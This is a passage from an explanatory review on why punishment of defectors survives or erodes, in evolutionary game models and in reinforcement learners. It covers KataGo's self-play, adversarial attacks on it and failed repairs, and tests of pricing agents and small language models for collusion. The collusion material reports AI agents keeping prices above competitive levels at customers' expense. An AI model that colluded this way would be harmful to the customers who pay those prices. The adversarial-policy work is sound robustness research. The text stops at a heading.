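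Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of parameters at random. When abstaining lowered a player's payoff below zero, punishers were nearly absent in the vast majority of cases. For punishers to persist, abstaining has to benefit the player, and its side effects must not disrupt the cycle.

### Paying for punishment in advance

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares two ways of punishing defectors. Peer punishers, as in the models above, pay for each fine after someone defects, much as villagers might confront a water thief after the theft. Pool punishers pay into a fund before the game, like villagers who pay a guard all year. Each defector's fine is proportional to the number of people who paid into the fund.

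They again use groups of five, a multiplier of 3 and an income of 1 for abstainers, but each contribution now goes only to the other four players, so contributing costs the full 1. A peer punisher pays 0.7 to impose a fine of 0.7. A pool punisher pays 0.7 into the fund in every game, and each payment adds 0.7 to the fine. When everybody contributes, peer punishers earn 2 each and pool punishers 1.3, so the fund costs pool punishers about a third of their income even though there is nobody to fine.

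Paying into a punishment fund lowers a player's earnings, so selection removes the payment if nothing protects it. Sigmund and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run when mutations are rare and players always copy whoever earns more. If the fund fines only defectors, then defectors, abstainers, and cooperators who don't pay into the fund each prevail two-sevenths of the time, and pool punishers, who do pay, prevail only one-seventh of the time. If the fund also fines cooperators who don't pay into it, pool punishers prevail all of the time.

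The fund can fine cooperators who don't pay into it because failing to pay is visible even when nobody defects. Among pool punishers, a plain cooperator saves 0.7 by not paying but loses 2.8 in fines, so plain cooperators are not neutral there, as they are when they drift in among peer punishers. Hauert and colleagues explained that such fines are ineffective among peer punishers because peer punishers cannot identify who doesn't support punishment.

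Peer punishers do well without this protection as long as players can abstain. In a population of M, their share of the time is (M + 2)/(M + 8), or about 94% for M = 100. Plain cooperators get only about 2%, because any defector among them is certain to take over. Neutral drift still breaks down peer punishment, but it returns after the population cycles through defection and abstention. When both kinds of punisher compete, peer punishers prevail if the fund ignores people who don't pay into it, and pool punishers prevail if it fines them. Neither kind survives if everyone has to play.

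Of the arrangements compared, only the standing fund prevents the loss rather than repairing it. It also withstands more mutation. Fining non-payers raises the mutation rate needed to destroy cooperation far above the roughly 1% that is enough without fines.

But Sigmund and colleagues assume that a fund with paying members will always impose its fines. If the fund could lose its readiness to fine anyone while members kept paying, that readiness would be another unused response. They mention the question of who guards the guardians but don't answer it.

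#### Punishers who make the group more productive

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the tie between punishers and plain cooperators in another way, by letting the multiplier on contributions depend on how many of each a group contains. Suppose five punishers contribute 1 each and the multiplier is 3.2, but replacing one of them with a plain cooperator lowers it to 3.15. Each member's payoff then falls from 2.2 to 2.15, so a player who gives up punishing loses 0.05 even though nobody defects.

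Wang and colleagues find that when payoffs only weakly influence imitation and mutations are rare, the long-run shares depend on the multiplier in just two kinds of group, those with only plain cooperators and those with only punishers. A higher multiplier in all-punisher groups favours punishers. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025) likewise finds that returns that respond to the state of the population can reduce free riding on punishers under certain conditions.

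Punishment persists in these models because it has a second use. That would be realistic if, for example, the people who watch for cheats also coordinate the work. If readiness to punish only deters cheating, the multiplier is the same in both groups and the tie returns.

### What mutation makes possible

Most of these calculations assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any of the other strategies. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) changed this assumption in the repeated game and the punishment game, and cooperation declined in both.

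For the repeated game, they used the eight deterministic strategies that depend only on the partner's last move. Each strategy consists of three instructions, so TFT is written as (1, 1, 0). When any strategy could mutate into any other, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities. When a mutation could change only one instruction, that range shrank sharply, and ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection intensity.

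This is probably because of how many of the three numbers must change to turn one rule into another. TFT is still one change away from ALLC, so punishment is as easy to lose as before. But ALLD, at (0, 0, 0), is two changes away from TFT. In the earlier population of 100, a TFT mutant had a 4.7% chance of replacing ALLD. When mutations change only one number at a time, suspicious TFT must first replace ALLD by drift, which has a 1% chance, before a mutation can produce TFT. ALLC is also one change away from a rule that defects whenever its partner has cooperated, which earns 29 against ALLC in the running example.

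In the punishment game, García and Traulsen made abstainers less likely to mutate into any of the strategies that take part. They suggest such mutations may be rarer because social life requires several genetic changes, or because people hesitate to join a risky venture. The lower mutation rate slows the recovery but does not change the drift from punishers to plain cooperators. Under strong selection, the shares given above for peer punishers imply that a population of 100 spends most of its time abstaining if mutations from abstaining to taking part are more than 53 times rarer than the others.

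They also tried a larger set of 24 strategies, in which contributors, defectors and abstainers can each punish any of the three groups. When mutations could change only one element of a strategy at a time, contributors who punish defectors remained among the most common types, but abstainers who punish nobody became common too.

Which strategies a model includes can matter as much as how they mutate. In 2025 García and Traulsen compared the original four strategies with this set of 24 and with an intermediate set of nine, in which abstainers can neither punish nor be punished. Under strong selection, the sets of four and nine led to the same level of cooperation, but cooperation collapsed with 24. Voluntary participation can therefore still restore cooperation when the model includes defectors who punish contributors, but only if abstainers cannot be punished. García and Traulsen argue that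 the choice of strategies should depend on the situation being modelled. People who stay home from a hunt, for example, may be unable to see who contributed and so have no basis for punishing anyone.

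## What reinforcement learning does to responses it seldom uses

Reward, like selection, cannot correct a response that an agent never uses. But a single learning agent has no births, deaths or mutations, so it can lose an unused response only if something else changes that response. Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm stores and updates the policy.

### A table keeps its unused entries

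Q-learning in its simplest form stores the agent's knowledge in a table. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total payoff the agent can expect from now on if it takes action a in state s, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest entry. After each round, the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the payoff of the round, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the step size. The discount factor γ sets the weight on later payoffs, so it has the same role as the continuation probability δ.

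Suppose the state in the running example is what both players did in the last round. There are four states and two actions, so the table has eight entries. If the agent values cooperation after mutual cooperation at 18 and receives another reward of 2, this round's estimate of that value is 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 18.2. With α = 0.1, the entry rises to 18.02, and the other seven do not change.

Two such agents that always cooperate will keep adjusting that single entry, but their responses to defection will not change, however long training lasts. These responses do not drift neutrally because the randomness in learning comes from experience, and the agents never experience defection.

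A frozen response can still go out of date. Other agents count as a fixed part of the environment only while they are not learning, as Garrido-Merchán notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). If the agent last updated an entry against a constant defector, that entry still reflects constant defection even if the partner has since learned to cooperate.

Most Q-learners also explore, taking a random action with some small probability ε. Exploration produces occasional defections, and the agents learn from how they respond to them. This learning can remove punishment as well as preserve it. As in the earlier example of an agent trained with TFT partners, when a TFT partner defects by accident, retaliating is worth about 11 and letting the defection pass is worth 20, so TFT players learn through exploration to stop punishing.

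Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, fares better. After a single defection, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation. The exploited player expects 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 by following the rule. Cooperating instead would earn −1 and leave the player in the same position, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 18 = 15.2, so exploration reinforces the punishment.

### Self-play Q-learners that end up punishing

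*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learning can take a pair of agents from constant defection to Pavlov. The agents remember one round and share a single Q-table, so each plays against a copy of itself. A policy is a fixed point if it chooses the best action in every state according to the values it produces. In this setting, only constant defection, grim and Pavlov are fixed points, which excludes tit-for-tat.

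Pavlov is a fixed point if exploration is rare enough and γ exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the running example, this ratio is (3 − 2)/(2 − 0), or one-half. The agents must also start with suitably optimistic estimates. With γ = 0.9, the entry for cooperating after mutual defection must lie between 0 and about 9.5, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between about 9.5 and 20.

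The proof is easiest to follow without exploration. Suppose the agents start with these entries:

| After | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 5 | 8 |
| Mutual cooperation | 12 | 15 |

Both agents defect at first and earn nothing, so the entry for defecting falls from 8 towards zero. Once it drops below 5, they try cooperating. In the state after mutual cooperation, defecting still has the higher entry, so they defect again. They alternate between the two states until that entry has fallen from 15 to below 12. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the value of cooperating climbs towards 20.

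The agents finish with Pavlov's punishment, which is to defect after a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected. They never see such a round in training, because they always make the same move as each other, so this response is left over from their initial policy of constant defection rather than learned. If their starting values had favoured cooperation after such rounds, the same training would have produced the same moves and ended with ALLC.

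Bertrand and colleagues show that agents that explore reach either Pavlov or the alternating policy with high probability, provided the step size and ε are small. In their simulations, cooperation never emerged at ε = 0.2. They also trained a neural network, first against a partner that moved at random and then against itself, with exploration falling from 50% to 1%. The network went from constant defection to Pavlov. It began to cooperate first after being exploited, then after mutual defection and after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000 it went back to defecting after being exploited, so self-play restored the punishment it had earlier removed.

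The shared table is a strong assumption. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners switched between several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

### Policy gradients weight states by how often they occur

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If J is the agent's expected payoff and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the standard formula for the direction of the update is, up to a constant factor,

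∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s).

The weight d(s) is the share of the agent's experience spent in state s, with later visits discounted. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use the corresponding formula for deterministic policies, which also averages over the states in the agent's experience.

Now consider one state, "the partner has just defected", and suppose the policy stores a separate number z for it. This number, the logit, determines the probability of punishing through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of 0 means that the agent punishes half the time, and a logit of 2 means about 88%. The formula then reduces to

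∂J/∂z = d × p(1 − p) × A,

where A is the advantage of punishing, the amount by which it raises the agent's payoff from that point on. Against a constant defector in the running example, A is 1, because withdrawing cooperation saves the cost c in that round and changes nothing afterwards.

When d is zero, there is no pressure on z. Selection in the evolutionary models also disappears when there are no defectors, because TFT's advantage over ALLC is proportional to their share of the population. Without any other force, a logit in an unreached state doesn't change, just as an entry in a Q-table doesn't.

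Training often adds such a force. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update, to stop parameters from growing too large. With a decay rate of 0.0001, the pull on a logit of 2 is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002. Since p(1 − p) is about 0.105 there, a unit advantage balances this pull when

d × 0.105 = 0.0002, or d ≈ 0.0019.

Learning maintains the response at that strength only if the state makes up at least 0.19% of experience, or about one round in 525. If the state occurs less often, the logit falls until the two forces balance again.

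| Share of experience after a defection | Probability of punishing once the forces balance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 0.19% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.02% | 62% |
| 0% | 50% |

Weight decay here leads the agent to punish defection half the time rather than to play ALLC, and that can be enough to deter defectors. In the running example, where the benefit-to-cost ratio is 3, punishing 37% of the time deters both single defections and constant defection. If the ratio were 2, deterrence would require punishing 56% of the time, and an agent that never met a defector would eventually punish too rarely.

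These figures apply to plain gradient ascent. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's updates, shift the break-even point. A larger advantage lowers the break-even point. For example, Pavlov's punishment is worth 2.8 after a single defection, so it breaks even at about 0.07% of experience.

#### Rewarding randomness

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action random. It might seem to wear away rarely used responses in the same way as weight decay. But the algorithm normally calculates the bonus on the states in its experience, so the visit share d multiplies it too. With a bonus of weight τ, the force on the logit becomes

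d × p(1 − p) × (A − τz).

How often the state occurs affects how fast the logit moves but not where it ends up. With an entropy bonus of weight τ = 0.01, a logit of 2 will not fall as long as punishing is worth more than 0.02. In a state that never occurs, the bonus has no direct effect.

The bonus can also help preserve punishment by ensuring that a few defections still occur. Cooperating with a Pavlov player is worth 0.8 more than defecting once. A bonus of weight 0.2 would hold the logit for cooperation at 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the agent would defect in about 1.8% of rounds, which is more than enough to maintain the partner's punishment against the weight decay above. With a weight of 0.1, the logit would be 8 and the agent would defect in about 0.03% of rounds, which is too few.

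### What changes in a neural network

Neural networks do not store a separate number for each state. They use the same parameters in many states, so an update meant for one situation also changes the response to others. A network with only two parameters is enough to show how this can remove punishment. Let the logit for defecting be

u + wx,

where x is 1 if the partner has just defected and 0 if it has just cooperated. With u = −2 and w = 4, the agent defects 12% of the time after cooperation and 88% of the time after defection.

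Suppose the partner now always cooperates and further training reduces the agent's unprovoked defections by lowering u to −6. The agent then defects after cooperation only 0.2% of the time, as intended. But u also contributes to the logit for punishing defection, which falls from 2 to −2. Although punishing never did badly in any round, its probability drops from 88% to 12%.

Whether training after cooperation also changes the response to defection depends on how the network represents the two situations. If x were −1 after cooperation and +1 after defection, training after cooperation would change u and w by opposite amounts, which would cancel out when the partner defects. A deep network learns its representation during training, so designers cannot simply choose one that keeps the responses separate.

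Weight decay can also weaken punishment more here than in a table. If an agent has u = −4 and w = 6, its logit after a defection is again 2. Ordinary play keeps correcting u, but nothing corrects w if the partner never defects. As w shrinks towards zero, the agent's response to defection approaches its response to cooperation, and it becomes almost an unconditional cooperator. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the same decay rate as before, the chance of punishing falls below 37% after about 550,000 updates. Holding w at 6 would require defections to make up about 0.57% of experience, three times the share needed in the table.

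Tang and Berseth give a general formula for such side effects. When the algorithm updates the policy on state s, the change in its output on another state s̄ is approximately

α × [∇π(s̄) · ∇π(s)] × (the direction of improvement at s).

The product in square brackets measures how much the two outputs depend on the same parameters. If the outputs are stored in a table, the product is zero for any two different states.

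#### Noise without correction

Each update uses a limited sample of experience, so it contains random error. Later updates correct this error in states that occur often, but in states the agent doesn't reach, errors carried over from other states accumulate uncorrected.

Suppose each update moves an unused logit up or down at random by 0.002. After a million updates, the typical displacement is 0.002 × √1,000,000 = 2, enough to cancel a logit of 2 or double it. This random walk is the closest counterpart to neutral drift in a single agent. A steady bias of 0.000002 per update would move the logit equally far in the same time, so even a small bias can determine which way the logit moves over a long training run.

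*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) shows how large these side effects can be in agents learning to play Atari games with neural-network versions of Q-learning. A single update changed the agent's preferred action in about 9% of states for one type of agent and 6% for another. The paper also surveyed more than 50 practitioners, whose median estimate was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the preferred action in 10% of states.

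Over ten million updates, an agent of the kind Schaul and colleagues studied changes its preferred action in the average state about a million times. Most of these changes don't improve performance. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped improving. Schaul and colleagues call the set of policies that earn the same payoff a "null space", through which an agent can keep moving. The neutral mutants of tit-for-tat (TFT) form a similar set.

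They attribute churn to noisy updates combined with networks in which every update can affect every state. Replacing the deep network with a linear one greatly reduced churn. So did a learning method that widened the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which suggests that a response with a large advantage is less likely to change.

The measurements used states from the agents' recent experience, so they don't show how quickly responses change in states that never occur. An action that flips can also flip back, so frequent changes don't imply permanent loss. In the Atari games, churn also served as exploration, and many agents learned well without any deliberate random actions. Similarly, a cooperating agent that occasionally flips to defection would give its partner some practice in punishing.

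Tang and Berseth also found churn in policy-gradient methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used one, limits how far each update can change the policy, but only in the states in the current batch of experience, so the policy can change more in other states. Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, penalizes changes to the network's output on a second batch. This reduced churn and usually improved performance. In a simulated walking task with a network four times the usual width, it raised PPO's average score from about 3,000 to 4,900.

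CHAIN draws its second batch from the agent's own experience. It can therefore protect a punishing response that has become rare only while the stored experience still contains some defections.

### Learning to punish before defection becomes rare

An agent can acquire a punishing response much faster than weight decay removes it. The policy discussed earlier has a separate logit for each state and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and a unit advantage. If the partner has just defected in half of the states the agent encounters, the logit for punishing rises from 0 to 2 in about 2,250 updates. If defections then stop, weight decay takes about 690,000 updates to halve it.

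If, from the start of training, only 0.01% of experience follows a defection, the same rise would take more than 11 million updates without weight decay. With weight decay it would never happen, because the logit would settle at about 0.25. Two agents that face equally few defections at the end of training can therefore respond to them differently if one of them met defectors early on.

Early training often provides this experience, since agents that act almost at random defect frequently. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of trading agents for 40,000 episodes. Defections and the punishments that followed became more common until about episode 18,000 and then declined, but all ten final pairs still punished a defection when the experimenters forced one. The decline may partly reflect the training schedule, which reduced random exploration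 over the first 30,000 episodes. The schedule also lowered the learning rate throughout, which would help preserve an earlier response.

The type of defection matters too. The agent learns to withdraw cooperation when it meets a constant defector and to forgive when a TFT player defects by accident. If such accidents account for 1% of experience, the probability of punishing falls from 88% to 12% in about 80,000 updates, far faster than through weight decay. An agent could learn to punish from early defectors, then unlearn this from later partners' harmless mistakes. Predicting its behavior requires knowing how many defections it met, of what kinds, and when.

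### Positions that self-play leaves out

An agent playing against itself mostly meets situations that its own policy produces. Self-play can therefore be a less thorough test than it seems, even though the opponent improves along with the agent. Go provides the clearest evidence of how much self-play can leave out.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned through self-play. They kept KataGo fixed and trained an opponent to beat it, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had. Although the opponent lost to amateurs, it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players.

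The adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

Wang and colleagues argue that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because an agent that discovers one learns to exploit it and then to defend against it. Such rings rarely arise in self-play, so KataGo had little chance to learn to handle them.

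This is evidence about untested responses rather than lost ones, because KataGo may never have been able to defend a ring. Its weaknesses did change during training. An attack that worked against the final network worked poorly against an early one, and the reverse was also true. But an attack tuned to one network may fail against another for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that the early network had a defence that later training removed. Go also has no cooperation for punishment to protect. The result is still relevant to punishment because it shows that a very strong record in self-play can coexist with a disastrous response to a situation that self-play seldom produces.

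#### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This was enough to stop the original opponent, which won none of 50 games against a later network that searched just 32 positions per move. But after further training against the repaired program, the opponent won 47% of games against a much stronger setting, again by capturing rings.

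In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more training and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

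| Repair | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Starting some games from attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It won only 4% of games when that program searched 4,096 positions per move, so the repairs made attacks harder. But every attacker in the table still won by capturing rings of slightly different shapes. A person who understood the original trick would have had little trouble with these variations.

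Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may give the agent little reason to explore.

The nine-round experiment also shows how an agent can retain a rarely needed response. The defended program continued to beat attackers from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the size of its training window, the stretch of recent games from which it learned. The window included games from every previous round, so the program kept training on old attacks after it had learned to defeat them.

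The same gap appears in agents that could cooperate. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices against copies of themselves. They found that the models learned a fixed rule that ignored the rival's price, since a copy never systematically cheats.

### When learners copy one another

Separate learners with frozen responses do not drift, but a population of them can if some are replaced by copies of others. Population-based training, for example, trains many agents in parallel and occasionally overwrites a weak performer with a copy of a strong one, usually with small changes to settings such as the learning rate.

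Suppose twenty tabular Q-learners all cooperate, and ten of them would punish a defector. No agent ever meets a defector, so learning leaves their responses to defection unchanged. All twenty also earn the same, so chance alone decides which agents get copied. If copying follows the Moran process, all twenty will have the same response after about 270 copying events on average. Half the time, that response is not to punish, so the population loses punishment even though no agent unlearned it.

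Neutral drift returns in this way when agents differ in how they would respond to a defection, their copies inherit that response, and the scores that decide which agents are copied don't depend on it. Even without deliberate mutation, separate random starts, different early partners and policy churn can all produce these differences. If the scores include matches against defectors, copying favours whichever response does better in those matches, and the process is no longer neutral.

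Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population may produce more robust agents than self-play. Varied opponents can bring an agent into states that its own copies would never produce. The benefit shrinks if copying makes the population uniform, because playing against its members is then no better a test than self-play.

Agents built on language models can also inherit strategies through copied parameters, written instructions or training on records of successful play. Copying the parameters or the exact text preserves unused responses, but training on records of successful cooperation doesn't, because those records contain no punishment to imitate. The model's response where punishment would be called for then depends on its earlier training, much as Bendor and Swistak's newcomer has to guess a neighbour's rule from the moves it sees.

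Written strategies can lose punishment when each generation summarizes the instructions it received. If a summary has a 2% chance of leaving out "stop cooperating with anyone who cheats", and later summaries never restore it, half of all lines of descent will have lost the instruction after about 34 generations. If summaries that lack it have a 1% chance of adding it back, the share without it settles at two-thirds, just above the 63% at which ALLD can invade a population of TFT and ALLC players in the running example. The outcome again depends on mutation, which here is how often the summarizer drops or restores the instruction.

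## Testing a trained agent by forcing a defection

Researchers can use a forced deviation test to find out how an agent would respond to a defector, which they cannot learn from its record of cooperation. They copy a running interaction, make the agent's partner defect in the copy, and compare the agent's later moves with those in the undisturbed original.

Tran and Yu ran this test on several kinds of agent in October 2026. Their procedure has four steps:

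1. Let the agents play for a while, then save the state of the game and everything that could affect their next moves, such as their history and notes.
2. In a copy, replace one agent's move with a defection for one round. Afterwards, let it follow its own policy again.
3. Continue both versions with the same random draws.
4. Subtract the original from the copy to find how much the partner's behaviour changed and how much the deviator gained or lost.

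The shared draws matter because many agents choose partly at random, so two copies could act differently even if nobody defected. Tran and Yu checked how often this happened by comparing copies without a defection. The copies gave the same answer 94–98% of the time when the language models ran on their own machines, but only 23–45% of the time through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't guarantee that fixed random draws will be repeated. The lower agreement makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them.

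The next table shows the test on the running example. Both agents follow the same rule, and the test forces one of them to defect once. Without the defection, each would expect 20 from that point on.

| Rule that both agents follow | Partner's next move | Deviator's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | Defects | 11.1 |
| Grim | Defects | 2.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defects | 19.2 |
| TF2T | Cooperates | 21 |
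| ALLC | Cooperates | 21 |

The deviator's total depends on its own later moves as well as its partner's. Two TFT players keep retaliating against each other, so the deviator loses almost 9. If it went back to steady cooperation, it would lose only 1.7 against the same partner. The test therefore has to examine the partner's response as well as the payoff.

### Where the test comes from

Economists developed the test to study pricing software. Two firms that both charge high prices are cooperating at their customers' expense. Undercutting the other firm is a defection, and cutting prices in reply is a punishment.

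In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) trained pairs of tabular Q-learners to set prices. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each firm had charged, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that the agents needed about a million periods to settle.

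The agents learned to charge prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one of them to cut its price for one period. Koulouris and Campajola recount that the other agent retaliated for a while, and both gradually returned to high prices. The retaliation could make the cut unprofitable, which suggested that the agents had learned to enforce high prices as well as charge them.

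The word "collusion" can refer to high prices alone or to high prices backed by punishment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, under which firms collude when their strategies reward high prices and punish departures from them. But the paper uses "algorithmic collusion" for high prices alone. A report that agents collude may therefore contain no evidence that they would punish a defection.

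### The arithmetic of one price cut

Tran and Yu used the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Each unit costs a firm 1.00 to supply. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

A firm that lowers its price takes some customers from the other firm and attracts some who would otherwise have bought nothing. The competitive price, at which neither firm gains in the current period by changing its price alone, is 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925.

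Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test makes one of them cut its price by 10%, to 1.63. In the next period, the partner charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. The partner has matched the full cut, so its response is 1 per unit of the cut.

| Firm's own price | Other firm's price | Firm's profit in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.328 |
| 1.63 | 1.81 | 0.367 |
| 1.81 | 1.63 | 0.230 |

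The deviator gains 0.039 in the period of the cut. If it returns to a price of 1.81 in the next period while its partner charges 1.63, it loses 0.098. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss counts as 0.093, so the deviator ends up 0.054 worse off, or about 24% of what a firm earns in one period at the competitive price. If the partner had ignored the cut, the deviator would have gained about 18% of that one-period profit.

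### Telling punishment from ordinary competition

A partner may lower its price after a cut simply because it has lost customers. If its rival cut its price from 1.81 to 1.63, a firm that cared only about its current profit would lower its own from about 1.62 to about 1.54. That is a drop of about 0.08, or 43% of the rival's cut.

Tran and Yu use this best response as their baseline and look for a response above it. If a partner only follows the baseline, the 10% cut in the example roughly breaks even, so the partner deters the cut to some extent without punishing strategically. The donation game needs no such correction, because defecting is always the best response within a round.

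Near the competitive price, a 10% cut loses money even if the partner does nothing, because the new price is too low. An unprofitable defection is therefore not enough to show that the partner punished it.

#### Agents known to punish

A test that finds no punishment may have been too weak to detect it, so Tran and Yu included positive controls, agents they knew would punish. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut by charging the competitive price for a period. Its response to a forced cut was 1.72 per unit of the cut, and the cut lost money.

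A control also failed in a second market, where traders privately learn what an asset is worth and decide how aggressively to trade on it. Large orders move the price against everyone, so the traders earn more together if they all hold back. When traders told to punish could see each other's orders, they responded clearly to a forced aggressive order. When they could see only the total of all orders, which included random ones, their response was too small to distinguish from zero, and they also punished when nobody had deviated. A lack of response is weak evidence that an agent does not punish if even traders told to punish cannot tell who defected.

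Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents based on Google's Gemini Pro stopped cooperating almost at once after an opponent deviated. But one of their example prompts tells the agent to punish an opponent that exploits it, so this result is closer to a positive control than to evidence of learned punishment, and may only show that the model follows instructions.

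#### Agents that cannot punish strategically

Tran and Yu also used placebos, agents with no strategic reason to punish. Some traded alone, and others were trained or told to consider only the current period.

In the trading market, Q-learners held back almost as much as a cartel would, covering 86% of the distance from the competitive level to the cartel level. When the test forced one of them to trade aggressively, its partner did not react, and the deviator gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. A placebo changed the interpretation of this restraint: learners that ignored the future held back even more, which the threat of punishment cannot explain. Random price movements had made aggressive orders look worse than they were, so the learners had stopped placing them.

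Another placebo test casts doubt on evidence of punishment from ordinary play. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that pricing agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did. The agents wrote about price wars and charged more when the researchers gave them plans that expressed concern about such wars. Tran and Yu repeated the set-up with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but told it to maximize only its current profit, so it had no reason to punish. Its prices still followed the rival's earlier prices about twice as closely as GPT-4's had in the original study.

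### The dispute over what the response means

Even a large response that makes defection unprofitable may not be a strategy in the usual sense. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reviews several objections to reading Calvano and colleagues' result as evidence of such a strategy.

Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that a price war follows whether one agent cuts its price or raises it. An agent that raises its price loses customers to its partner, so the partner has nothing to retaliate for. Tran and Yu reproduced this result with Q-learners, which lowered their prices by 1.27 per unit after a forced cut and 1.26 per unit after a forced rise.

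This does not rule out a punishment strategy, because some standard punishment strategies have the same property. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms keep a high price only if every firm charged exactly that price in the previous period. Otherwise, they return to the competitive price permanently, whether the deviation was a price rise or a cut. In another version, the firms climb back to the high price in steps, and any deviation sends them back to the start. But the same reaction could come from leftover table entries that the agents never learned to use as a threat.

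Another objection is that the pattern of retaliation and recovery can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor schemes of reward and punishment. To be certain that the strategies are an equilibrium, one would have to check every way a single firm could deviate. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that researchers have done this for firms with two possible prices, but that with 15 prices there are too many strategies to enumerate. A strategy that assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 states can take more than 10²⁶⁴ forms.

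The equations that García and van Veelen used to test whether an automaton is a Nash equilibrium can also check a frozen pair of agents without enumeration. They work for a table with 225 states, but they do not show how the partner came to respond as it does.

In *Artificial collusion*, which circulated for several years before it appeared in 2026, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel question whether firms would use these algorithms. As Frick summarizes their argument, high prices may reflect a failure to learn the best strategy, and a firm that could exploit its rival's algorithm would choose a different one. Calvano and colleagues addressed the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion in 2023 in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, and Tran and Yu write that the meaning of agents' responses to a forced defection is still debated.

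Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a particular defection would be profitable. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it makes the deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. The origin of the response matters more for predictions, because if it is left over from early training, there is less reason to expect it to extend to other defections or survive further training.

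### Language models trained on price competition

Tran and Yu trained small language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method samples several answers to the same situation and raises the probability of those with a higher reward than the group's average. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

#### Self-play

The model Qwen3-0.6B began by charging far more than a monopolist would. After 150 rounds of training against copies of itself, it set all but 2 of 8,000 prices at its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.473.

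The model had not learned to compete in general. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts of money in the market by ten, the competitive markup became 4.73, but the model still added about 0.50. It also did not respond to a forced price cut, whereas a firm maximizing its current profit would have changed its price by 0.41 for each unit of the cut.

In the trading market, self-play produced a fixed rule that happened to look like cooperation. The model learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's stated value. At one level of random trading, this earned it 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. But it placed the same orders when it traded alone, and a forced deviation was profitable because its partner did not react.

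#### Training against tit-for-tat

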